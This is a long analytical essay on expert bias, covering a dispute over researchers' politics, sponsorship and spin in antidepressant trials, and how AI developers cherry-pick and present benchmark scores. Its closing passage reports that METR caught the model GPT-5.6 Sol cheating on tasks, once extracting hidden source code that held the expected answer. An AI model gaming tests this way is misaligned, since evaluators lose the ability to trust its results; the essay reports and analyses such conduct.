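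Borjas and Breznau also reply that they had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample and of data collected for another purpose, and that the critics have presented no new evidence that would require a correction. The original paper does describe the analysis as exploratory, and it warns that there were few anti-immigration teams and that some researchers may have concealed unpopular views.

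However, the paper also reports that the effect was significant at the 10% level in 88.2% of 883 alternative models, and treats this as strong evidence of robustness. Auspurg and Brüderl's 84 models directly challenge that claim, so this part of the reply is weak.

The two counts can differ so widely because they come from different sets of models. Borjas and Breznau combined the options in their own tables, while their critics varied other choices, such as the outcome and the weighting. Neither set is a random sample of reasonable analyses, and neither 88% nor three in 84 is the probability that the effect exists. All the models also draw on the same 71 teams, so 883 of them provide much less evidence than 883 independent studies would.

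Researchers also have no agreed way to decide which models are reasonable. In an earlier exchange, Auspurg proposed that researchers restrict their analyses to a smaller set of justified models. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answered in *Reply to Auspurg* that experts disagree about what is justified, and that a model Auspurg favours can sometimes increase bias. The same difficulty arises here, because each side's conclusion depends on the models it accepts.

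In the preprint of their reply, Breznau and Borjas suggest that their critics, Auspurg and Brüderl, may themselves be biased, noting that the pair have published checks of more than ten studies and found all of them flawed. If 40% of published findings were robust, the probability that ten randomly chosen studies would all fail is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But critics rarely choose studies at random, and people who look for doubtful papers should find many. Even if the critics did hope to find faults, readers would still have to decide whether the four teams belong in the analysis.

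In *The new rule in economics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman criticises how both papers by Borjas and Breznau mark statistical significance. The original article gives a star to results with p below 0.10, and a table in the reply gives one to results with p below 0.20. Readers of his blog pointed out that economists often use the 0.10 threshold, but Gelman had never seen 0.20. He doesn't think noisy results are worthless, and would prefer the authors to say openly that their data are noisy. His criticism applies less to the main gap of 0.085, which has a p-value of 0.008, than to several of the weaker results.

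The experiment provides only weak evidence that researchers' politics affected their estimates. The raw averages differ in the predicted direction, but the size and significance of the effect depend on disputed choices. The experiment also doesn't show that scientists are unbiased, because with nine anti-immigration teams and such wide intervals, it could easily miss a moderate bias. The safest finding is the original one from 2022, that competent teams can get very different answers from the same data.

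### What skill and experience predicted

Settling the dispute about analytical skill requires comparing more and less skilled scientists, which few of these studies do. Koehler reported that the strength of people's beliefs mattered, but this does not measure skill. The immigration experiment came closer by combining researchers' experience of teaching, publishing and using statistical methods into an index. However, the index does not test whether they draw correct conclusions.

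In Borjas and Breznau's main regression, teams' estimates were 0.034 higher for each standard deviation increase in their skill index and 0.041 lower for each standard deviation increase in their experience of the topic. Both results are statistically significant and about as large as the 0.027 difference between pro-immigration and moderate teams. Nobody knows the true effect of immigration, so the figures can't show whether skilled teams were more accurate.

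More skilled teams reported fewer strongly negative results but not fewer strongly positive ones, so skill did not simply make teams more cautious.

Four or five other participants rated each research design without knowing who had proposed it or what it had found. Their ratings give a rough measure of quality. The next table shows the average ratings and skill of each kind of team, in standard deviations from the overall mean.

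| | Pro-immigration | Moderate | Anti-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical skill | 0.25 | −0.18 | −0.38 |
| Reviewers' rating of the design | −0.33 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The pro-immigration teams had the most statistical skill and the lowest ratings. Borjas and Breznau take the low ratings of both committed groups as a sign that ideology lowers the quality of research. They also acknowledge that reviewers may have preferred conventional designs similar to the study that everyone had just reproduced. An unusual design might be closer to the truth, and the ratings would then measure conformity, much as Kahan worried that agreement among scientists might.

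None of these figures tests the claim that skill increases bias, which would require comparing the political gap among skilled teams with the gap among less skilled ones. Borjas and Breznau used skill only as a control, which assumes that the gap is the same for both. They also repeated the analysis using only the views of each team's most statistically skilled member, and found a gap of 0.061 (standard error 0.015). If that result is sound, statistical skill does not prevent the bias, but it could still increase or reduce it.

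Training in economics does not seem to remove the influence of a famous name. In November 2025, IZA, a labour economics research institute, publicised a study of whether economics students respond more to the authority of a source than to the substance of an argument. PhD students were the most biased group, even though they claimed to judge independently.

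## Does a sponsor's money change results, or only how they are published and worded?

Medicine has the most evidence of any field on experts with a financial interest, because companies pay for much of the testing of their own products. Industry funds an estimated 70% of clinical trials, as Oostrom (2024) notes in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*. Many trials test the same few drugs, so researchers can compare what different sponsors report.

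A sponsor's money could bias the published evidence in three ways. A company's scientists can design or analyse a trial in a way that favours its drug, the company can leave an unfavourable trial unpublished, or the writers can describe a disappointing result in flattering words. Leaving a trial unpublished takes no expertise, unlike designing a respectable trial that is likely to succeed.

### Well-run trials with favourable results

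*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review of medical evidence by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

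Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they kept track of those patients afterwards. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who is getting which treatment. The reviewers conclude that the usual quality checks cannot explain the bias.

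A quality checklist covers how researchers carried out a trial, so a company's trial can score perfectly even if it compares the company's drug with a weak competitor. Oostrom found that companies do choose weaker comparison drugs. She also found that they fund trials of drugs that are more effective to begin with, which is sensible and not a bias. The figure of 1.27 combines both effects with any real distortion, so readers can't use it to decide how far to discount a sponsored result.

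### The same drugs with a different sponsor

Oostrom avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs. Wyeth, for example, made the antidepressant Effexor and paid for 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them. Three other trials compared the two drugs without Wyeth as the sole funder, and Effexor did better in only one.

She applied the same idea to 509 published randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. She counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer had funded the trial or had ties to an author. The next table shows her method for trials comparing the antidepressant paroxetine with a placebo. A patient counted as responding if their depression score fell by at least half.

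| | Responded to paroxetine | Responded to placebo | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine sponsored | 47% | 31% | 16 |
| Paroxetine not sponsored | 25% | 23% | 2 |

The sponsor effect for this pair is the difference between the last two figures, or 14 percentage points.

To pool the results for all the drugs, Oostrom measured each treatment's advantage over the placebo, or over the weakest treatment if the trial had no placebo. The average advantage was 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship added 0.17 (95% interval roughly 0.07 to 0.27), about half the average advantage. Sponsored drugs were also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant benefit, where the average likelihood was 24%.

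Sponsorship was not random, and companies tend to test a drug earlier than other sponsors do. If lucky early results helped a drug reach the market, it would look worse in later trials regardless of who paid for them. Oostrom checked this by using only trials published after approval, and the effect fell slightly, from 0.17 to about 0.15. It fell to 0.10 when she gave large trials more weight, and for antipsychotics alone it was too small to distinguish from zero. The sponsor effect is therefore probably real, but 0.17 may be a little high.

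Differences in trial design explained little of the sponsorship effect. When Oostrom accounted for each trial's length, size and dose, and for the patients' age, sex, initial severity and dropout rate, the effect fell only from 0.17 to 0.16. She also estimated that sponsors' choice of conditions that suited their own drug explained 4% of the total effect, but this estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from −38% to 45%. She could not observe everything that matters, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients.

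Her method also can't detect the choice of a weak competitor, because she compares only trials with the same competitor. That choice takes expert knowledge, and no check of the data would reveal it. Her result therefore suggests that once sponsors have picked the drugs, they gain little from the design choices she could measure, but it can't show that design as a whole matters little.

Researchers could also bias a trial by trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. If many did so, results would cluster just past the usual threshold for significance. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani found no such cluster in drug trials reported to ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public registry (*Phacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*). Oostrom found weak signs of one in the published trials she studied, but for sponsored and unsponsored drugs alike.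 Neither result suggests that sponsors' statisticians are the main source of bias.

### Trials that never reached a journal

Oostrom had better evidence for selective publication. Her data included 77 unpublished trials, which other researchers had obtained from regulators, registries and companies. Among sponsored drugs, an advantage one standard deviation larger was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publication. Among unsponsored drugs, the increase was 3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference probably reflects what companies chose to submit, because if journals were rejecting weak results, independent researchers should have had the same trouble publishing them.

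How much of the sponsor effect this explains depends on how many trials are missing. Oostrom found 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, but her data contained results for only 23% of them. She then estimated what the sponsor effect would be if her data included the rest.

| Assumption about the missing trials | Share of the sponsor effect that disappears |
|---|---|
| Only the known unpublished trials are missing | 20% |
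| Each known unpublished trial represents four | About 50% |
| Every trial in the data, published or not, represents four | About 90% |

Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the effect, but only the 20% estimate is based entirely on trials with known results. The other two assume that trials still hidden resemble the unpublished ones that came to light, and the 90% estimate counts each of those unpublished trials 19 times. Some registered trials may be missing for practical reasons, such as a lack of patients, and their results might not have been unfavourable. A reasonable guess is that publication bias explains half of the effect, but the data don't establish this.

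The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds records that remove much of this guesswork. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug. It must state in advance how it will analyse the data, then give the FDA the results of that analysis and the raw data. The FDA's records therefore show a trial's results as they stood before anyone decided what to publish.

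In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared this file with what journals had published. They examined 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive anyway | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
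| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) seemed positive. The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive. The drugs also looked more effective in the journals, with an average effect of 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data. The increase was 11% to 69% for individual drugs and 32% overall.

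The 11 articles in the fourth column involved more than optimistic phrasing. In each of these trials, the result for the planned main outcome was not statistically significant. Nine articles left that result out, and the other two put a more favourable one ahead of it. Even a reader with statistical training could not have noticed the nine omissions without seeing the original plan.

The table also gives likelihood ratios. Favourable articles appeared for 97% of the positive trials and 31% of the negative or questionable ones, so a favourable article had a likelihood ratio of only about 3 in favour of a positive trial. No article appeared for 61% of the negative or questionable trials and 3% of the positive ones, so a missing article had a likelihood ratio of about 23 against a positive trial. A missing article was therefore much stronger evidence than a favourable one, but only to someone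 who knew that the trial existed.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unfavourable trials or journals had rejected them. They also had no independent trials for comparison, so their study measures how misleading the literature was, but not how much of that was due to money. Oostrom's comparison partly fills this gap, since independent researchers did publish their weak results.

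### After journals required registration

In 2005, a group of leading medical journals stopped accepting trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. Registration lets outsiders see which results were never published, though it doesn't force anyone to publish them.

In Oostrom's data, the sponsor effect fell from 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 to about 0.07 in later ones, a statistically significant change. The effect was also close to zero among preregistered trials, compared with 0.19 among the rest. This second comparison is less certain because only 12% of her sample was preregistered, and the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

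Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found a similar improvement when they repeated the antidepressant study for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the 30 trials to be positive, and all 15 appeared in journals. Of the other 15, seven (47%) appeared with their unfavourable results plainly stated, compared with about a tenth for the older drugs. Six were never published. The last two appeared in one article, which pooled their data and did not use the planned method for handling patients who dropped out. The pooled result was statistically significant, though neither trial's result had been.

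The journals overstated the effect of the newer drugs by 0.05 standard deviations, half as much as for the older ones. Because the newer drugs also had a smaller real effect, the overstatement fell by less as a percentage of the real effect, from 32% to about 21%. The overstatement disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

A few companies' decisions can change these figures a lot. Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, while the two newest drugs showed no bias. The study covered only four drugs, too few to show whether the whole industry improved or only some companies became more open.

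It is also hard to credit registration alone, because a 2007 law required companies to post results publicly, and by then companies were facing lawsuits and critical studies. The government has enforced the law weakly. Turner and colleagues report that it had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected. Registration probably helped, since both studies found the change one would expect if hiding a trial had become harder, but neither study can separate its effect from that of the other pressures.

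### Spin in disappointing trials

Companies and university researchers both have to describe the unfavourable trials they publish. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) examined 72 trials published in December 2006 whose primary outcome, the measure meant to decide the trial, was not statistically significant. They looked for spin, meaning reporting that played up the treatment or distracted readers from the non-significant result, whatever the authors' motive.

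*“Spin” in wound care research* (2013) recounts that Boutron and colleagues found spin in 49 abstracts (68%) and 44 main texts (61%). They thought it could come from ignorance, unconscious bias or a deliberate wish to deceive, and a reader of the article can't tell which.

Others have since repeated the exercise in many branches of medicine. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 reports. In those that examined trials with a non-significant primary outcome, the median share of abstracts with spin was about 60%. Individual fields vary:

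- *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* gives 57% of abstracts and 67% of main texts, from 93 trials.
- *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* gives 33% and 40%, for the field's five highest-impact journals.
- *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* gives 78% of 51 abstracts.

Some of the variation must come from the raters, since deciding what counts as spin takes judgement. A non-significant result doesn't prove that a treatment is useless, and a small trial may find a promising difference that it can't confirm. An author can reasonably say so and ask for a larger trial, but authors often go further. In the studies that Chiu and colleagues reviewed, an average of 30% of abstracts had a high level of spin, for instance because they recommended the treatment without stating that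 the main result was not significant. More recently, *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) identified spin in 25 of 71 trials, most often optimistic language such as "encouraging".

Company money does not seem to be the main cause of spin. Chiu and colleagues combined data on 1,110 studies and found that industry-funded ones were 1.08 times as likely as others to contain spin (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.34). The Cochrane review does suggest some influence, because conclusions agreed with results only 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others, but only six papers had examined this. Academics also need their treatments to succeed, if only to get credit, and they appear to spin their failures about as much as industry-funded researchers do.

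Companies sometimes spin results on purpose. Chiu and colleagues describe internal drug-company emails about studies of gabapentin. In one email, with the subject line "spinning Serpell", after the lead investigator, the writer asked how to make an unfavourable comparison sound better than it looked on the graphs.

### How spin affects trained readers

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) tested whether spin misleads expert readers. They ran a randomised trial using abstracts about cancer treatments. Each abstract came from a real trial with a non-significant primary outcome and had spin in its conclusion. The researchers wrote a second version of each without the spin. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, the 300 readers were clinicians who had written up, run or reviewed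 trials. Half read the abstracts with spin and half read the versions without it.

Clinicians who read the version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (interval 0.07 to 1.35). The sample size and interval imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the effect was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen reader of the version with spin would rate the treatment higher than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if spin had no effect.

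The same readers rated the trials with spin as less rigorous, by 0.59 points. They apparently sensed a problem with the study but still had a better opinion of the treatment. They were also more interested in reading the full article, which might have corrected that opinion. Their views on the importance of the study and the need for another trial did not differ significantly.

This is the most direct evidence available that skilled writers can make an unfavourable result more persuasive to trained readers, but the effect is small and could be close to zero. In 2017, Chiu and colleagues found no other randomised trial of how spin affects readers. Three later trials, with 300 readers each, used health news stories instead of abstracts. In the trial about pre-clinical research, readers rated the chance that a treatment would help patients at 7.5 out of 10 when the stories contained spin and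 5.8 when they did not. The larger effect might mean that training protects readers against spin, but the texts differed as well as the readers.

The cancer experiment has other limits. The clinicians gave ratings rather than treating patients, so nobody knows whether spin would have changed what they prescribed. Removing spin can also mean removing a favourable secondary result, in which case the two groups saw slightly different evidence as well as different wording. Professional researchers wrote every abstract with spin, so the experiment can't show whether better analysts write more persuasive spin than worse ones.

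### Which route carries most of the bias

The older antidepressant trials show roughly how much of the overstated effect came from leaving trials out and how much came from the way published trials were reported. By the FDA's figures, the average effect was 0.31 standard deviations across all the trials and 0.37 across the published ones. The journal articles gave an average of 0.41 for those same published trials. Missing trials therefore account for about 0.06 of the 0.10 overstatement, and the other 0.04 comes from how the articles reported their trials. Most of that 0.04 is due to replacing one outcome or analysis with another, since wording alone can't change an effect size.

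Selective publication is thus the largest measured source of bias in these trials, and Oostrom's estimates support this. Trial design could introduce about as much bias, because neither study can detect the advantage a company gets from choosing a weak competitor. Wording affects the numbers least, but it can still influence people who read only the abstract.

Withholding a trial takes very little analytical skill, and a manager can do it even when the scientists who ran the trial have judged it correctly. The drug evidence therefore supports the view that pay and role matter more than skill, but mainly in what organisations choose to release. It is much weaker evidence on whether individual experts deceive themselves.

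Turner and colleagues could count 23 missing articles because the FDA had a list of trials, which companies had drawn up before they knew the results. No regulator holds a comparable list for AI models. Outsiders usually don't know how many tests an AI developer ran or what it planned to measure. When a system card leaves out a test, readers can't tell whether the developer got a bad result or never ran the test.

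Outsiders can check an AI developer's results more easily than doctors can check a drug company's. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can run a public benchmark on it, as ARC Prize did with Astra, whereas a late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average. They can't do this for models that a developer never releases, or for tests that only the developer can run.

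## How AI developers choose and present capability scores

People who use AI developers' published benchmark scores disagree about how far to trust them. Some think the scores are broadly reliable, because anyone with access to a model can rerun a public test and expose an exaggeration. Others think the scores are systematically flattering, because the developer picks the model, the test and the settings, and gains customers from high scores.

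### Do outsiders get the same scores?

The best evidence for the first position comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models. It took one model from each of eight developers and compared the reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, with its own measurements.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
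| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI tested each model separately and found no significant difference, so it concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But a test of one model can detect only a large difference. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a reported score would have to differ from Epoch AI's by more than 5 points to count as significant.

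Averaging over the whole table gives a more sensitive test:

average gap = 5.3 / 8 = 0.66 points

standard error = √58.5 / 8 = 0.96 points

The 58.5 is the sum of the squared standard errors. The 95% interval runs from −1.2 to +2.5 points, so the data are compatible with no inflation, but also with an average inflation of up to about 2.5 points.

The last row doesn't really belong in the comparison, because Mistral had not reported a score and Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Without that row, the average gap is 1.14 points and the upper end of the interval is 3.1.

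Epoch AI's standard errors may also be too large for this purpose. They seem to include variation from the choice of test questions, which cancels out when both sides use the same questions. The seven remaining gaps have a standard deviation of only 1.0. Calculated from that spread, the standard error of the average gap of 1.14 is about 0.4, which makes a small real inflation likely. This calculation uses only seven numbers, so it is weak evidence.

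Inflating a score by one point would hardly change what a reader should think a model can do, but it could change which model ranks first, since the reported scores of Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are within two points of one another.

Epoch AI warns that its result may not hold for other benchmarks. GPQA Diamond needs no elaborate harness, so a developer has relatively few settings to choose. One trick is to have the model answer each question many times and count only the most common answer, but Epoch AI found no evidence that anyone had done this. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that on some other benchmarks, outside researchers have reported lower scores than the models' creators did.

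Epoch AI has also had a conflict of interest. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the development of FrontierMath and had apparently told Epoch AI to keep the funding secret until OpenAI unveiled its o3 model. This is a reason for other organisations to repeat the GPQA comparison, though the gap for OpenAI's model is unremarkable.

### The best of 27

Much of the evidence for the second position comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

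1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points on Chatbot Arena should win 64% of votes between them, and one that leads by 20 points should win 53%. Small differences matter commercially. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that a few developers were privately testing many variants of a model, with the option of publishing only the best score. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. The abstract of the published version adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model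 public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each variant's score is its true level plus a random error that depends on who happened to vote, and the developer publishes the one with the luckiest error. If the errors follow a normal curve, the expected inflation is:

| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors |
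|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a small model. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points, or a standard error of about 11. With errors of that size, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points too high.

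LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disagreed in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error, so the difference was just noise. That is correct, but a developer that can pick the higher score benefits from that noise.

LMArena also objected to the size of the claimed gain. Singh and colleagues had run a simulation, and they describe its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Since the best of 50 should be 2.25 standard errors too high, this implies a standard error of about 5 points, and a gain of about 10 points for the best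 of 27. The two sides accept the same statistics, and the remaining question is how many votes each private variant had received when the developer chose among them.

New votes also reduce the inflation. If a variant is selected on 3,000 votes and then receives 3,000 more from new users, half of the inflation disappears. LMArena is right that the bias shrinks towards zero over time, but it is largest on launch day, when most of the news coverage appears. LMArena said that in future, if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

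LMArena also argued that private testing helps developers find their best model, which is good for users. This is partly true when the variants differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error of each measurement is also 10, the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 14. The best of 27 variants will then score about 28 points above the average variant. About 14 of those points are real and the rest are luck.

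The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says that its testing rules have been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it helped Cohere, an AI developer, test nine. *The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that several of its researchers work at Cohere and says that they began the study after Cohere's models seemed to get too few votes. LMArena has an interest in defending its leaderboard. Whatever either side's interests, a score selected from 27 variants would be inflated even if every company had the same opportunity.

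### Llama 4

Users benefit from the real part of that gain only if the developer releases the variant it tested. Meta did not do so with Llama 4. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprinted news report from April 2025, Meta admitted advertising scores for a version that differed from the one it gave developers. The journalist Forlini (2026) recalls in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that Meta denied artificially boosting its results in this way.

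In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He also said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved.

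LeCun's account is imperfect evidence. He did not lead the Llama 4 team, and he had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He had also fallen out with Meta's new leadership and was leaving to start a company built on a rival approach. But he had been a senior insider, and his account fits what Meta had already admitted about the leaderboard version.

Llama 4 Maverick is also in Epoch AI's table. Its gap of 2.8 points is the largest of the eight but only one standard error, so it passed the test. If LeCun is right, a developer can mislead readers about a model even when its score on a particular benchmark survives an independent check, because checking that score can't reveal that another score reported beside it came from a different model.

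### Contamination, cherry-picking and misreporting

Most questionable practices in model evaluation are forms of contamination, cherry-picking or misreporting. Contamination means that material from the test has influenced the model's training. Cherry-picking means choosing among tests, settings or comparisons after seeing which ones are favourable. Misreporting means making claims or using displays that the results don't justify. Some practices, often called amplifiers, make the others more effective, and some prevent outsiders from checking the work. A developer can do several of these things by accident. Contamination is the easiest to miss because training data contain so much of the internet.

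OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have read about these flaws in training (a problem called contamination), OpenAI built a second version from 20 flaws that were at most three months old, and Astra scored 39% on it. The 61-point drop doesn't measure contamination, since the new tasks may be harder and OpenAI warns that some may be impossible under the test's rules. OpenAI deserves credit for building the second test and publishing the result, but it put the 100% in the opening paragraph of the announcement and the 39% much further down, in a table.

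Some benchmarks offer little protection against contamination. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that OpenAI, which had paid for FrontierMath, had made only a verbal agreement not to train its new model on the benchmark. Outsiders can't verify that OpenAI kept the agreement, though this doesn't show that the company broke it.

*Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, by the AI safety researcher Chan, gives an example of cherry-picking from 2024. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering, but the rival scores in the same chart came from tests without this instruction. GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the rivals' conditions. The chart's caption mentioned the step-by-step method but did not make clear that only GPT-4o had used it.

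In Chan's other example, Anthropic compared its Claude 3 Opus with the scores that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier. OpenAI was already selling a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. The effect is similar to testing a drug against a weak competitor, but Chan thinks Anthropic's choice was not unreasonable. OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new scores, so a rival could easily use outdated ones.

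*The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download and found that 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from elsewhere. Only eight reran the rival models under a single set-up. Readers of the other 32 can't easily tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or from the test conditions.

A chart from the launch of GPT-5 in 2025 misrepresented the results even though its numbers were correct. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI gave scores of 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o, but drew the bars for o3 and GPT-4o at the same height. At a glance, GPT-5 seemed far ahead of both. This was probably carelessness, as nobody who wanted to deceive would print the correct figures on the bars.

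Broad claims based on selected tests are harder to excuse. OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but its own table shows Astra scoring 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability, below three Anthropic models that score between 62.1 and 65.7. Readers can see these scores in the table, which supports Chan's view that specific claims about benchmarks are almost always correct even when the headline is misleading.

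Errors in a benchmark's answer key add noise to its scores, which increases the gain for a developer that tests several versions and publishes the best. OpenAI released the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026, after developers had spent 18 months advertising their scores on it. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) treats the benchmark's retirement as the most visible case of a wider problem that includes wrong reference answers and contamination.

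Outsiders can't notice any of this when developers leave out details. OpenAI reported that Astra had a hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) of 4.2% on an internal benchmark. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of test items. The standard error would be 2 percentage points with 100 items and 0.2 with 10,000, so readers can't tell whether a two-point change is more than chance.

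*Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined more than 50,000 published evaluation results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. The gaps were largest when developers reported on their own models.

### Astra's changing numbers

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, the clearest recent example of a legitimate choice changing a result. ARC Prize paid less for the higher-scoring run, about $18,800 compared with about $26,100 for the Standard run, which supports OpenAI's argument that the Standard harness wastes much of the model's effort.

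OpenAI's own table puts the mismatched scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in one row, along with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote explains that Astra's run used OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed, but it does not give the 62.7%. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A reader of OpenAI's table would think that Astra was over three times as good as Claude Opus 5, when much of that lead came from the software around the model.

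ARC Prize published every result with its cost and will show both harnesses on its leaderboard from now on. OpenAI led its announcement with one score. The announcement had less space than a technical report, but its footnote had room for the 62.7% figure.

OpenAI also chose the 99.9% figure late. According to Forlini, the draft it sent to journalists before the launch gave a score of 98.6%, the result at "max" effort. The change followed OpenAI's stated rule that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". If the model performed equally well at all six effort levels, the highest of the six scores would overstate its true performance by about 1.3 standard errors on average.

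Other figures moved after publication. Forlini compared archived copies of the page from 3 September with the version online the next day.

| Score | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
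| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench with recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have a few points of noise and that it had made corrections so that users could compare models properly. Reuel and Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, found the changes unsurprising because test settings are usually still changing in the last days before a launch.

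The changes are weak evidence of bias. Several made Astra look better, but the rise in Sol's ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement look smaller, and two Anthropic models gained about two points each on a health benchmark. A later version of OpenAI's page also restores the first figure in every row, which suggests confusion more than a plan. A record of which scores OpenAI's staff decided to recheck would help show whether they mainly rechecked the disappointing ones.

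### Three ways to count cheating

Researchers with no model to sell face equally consequential choices. METR produced estimates of 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same attempts. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one attempt, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

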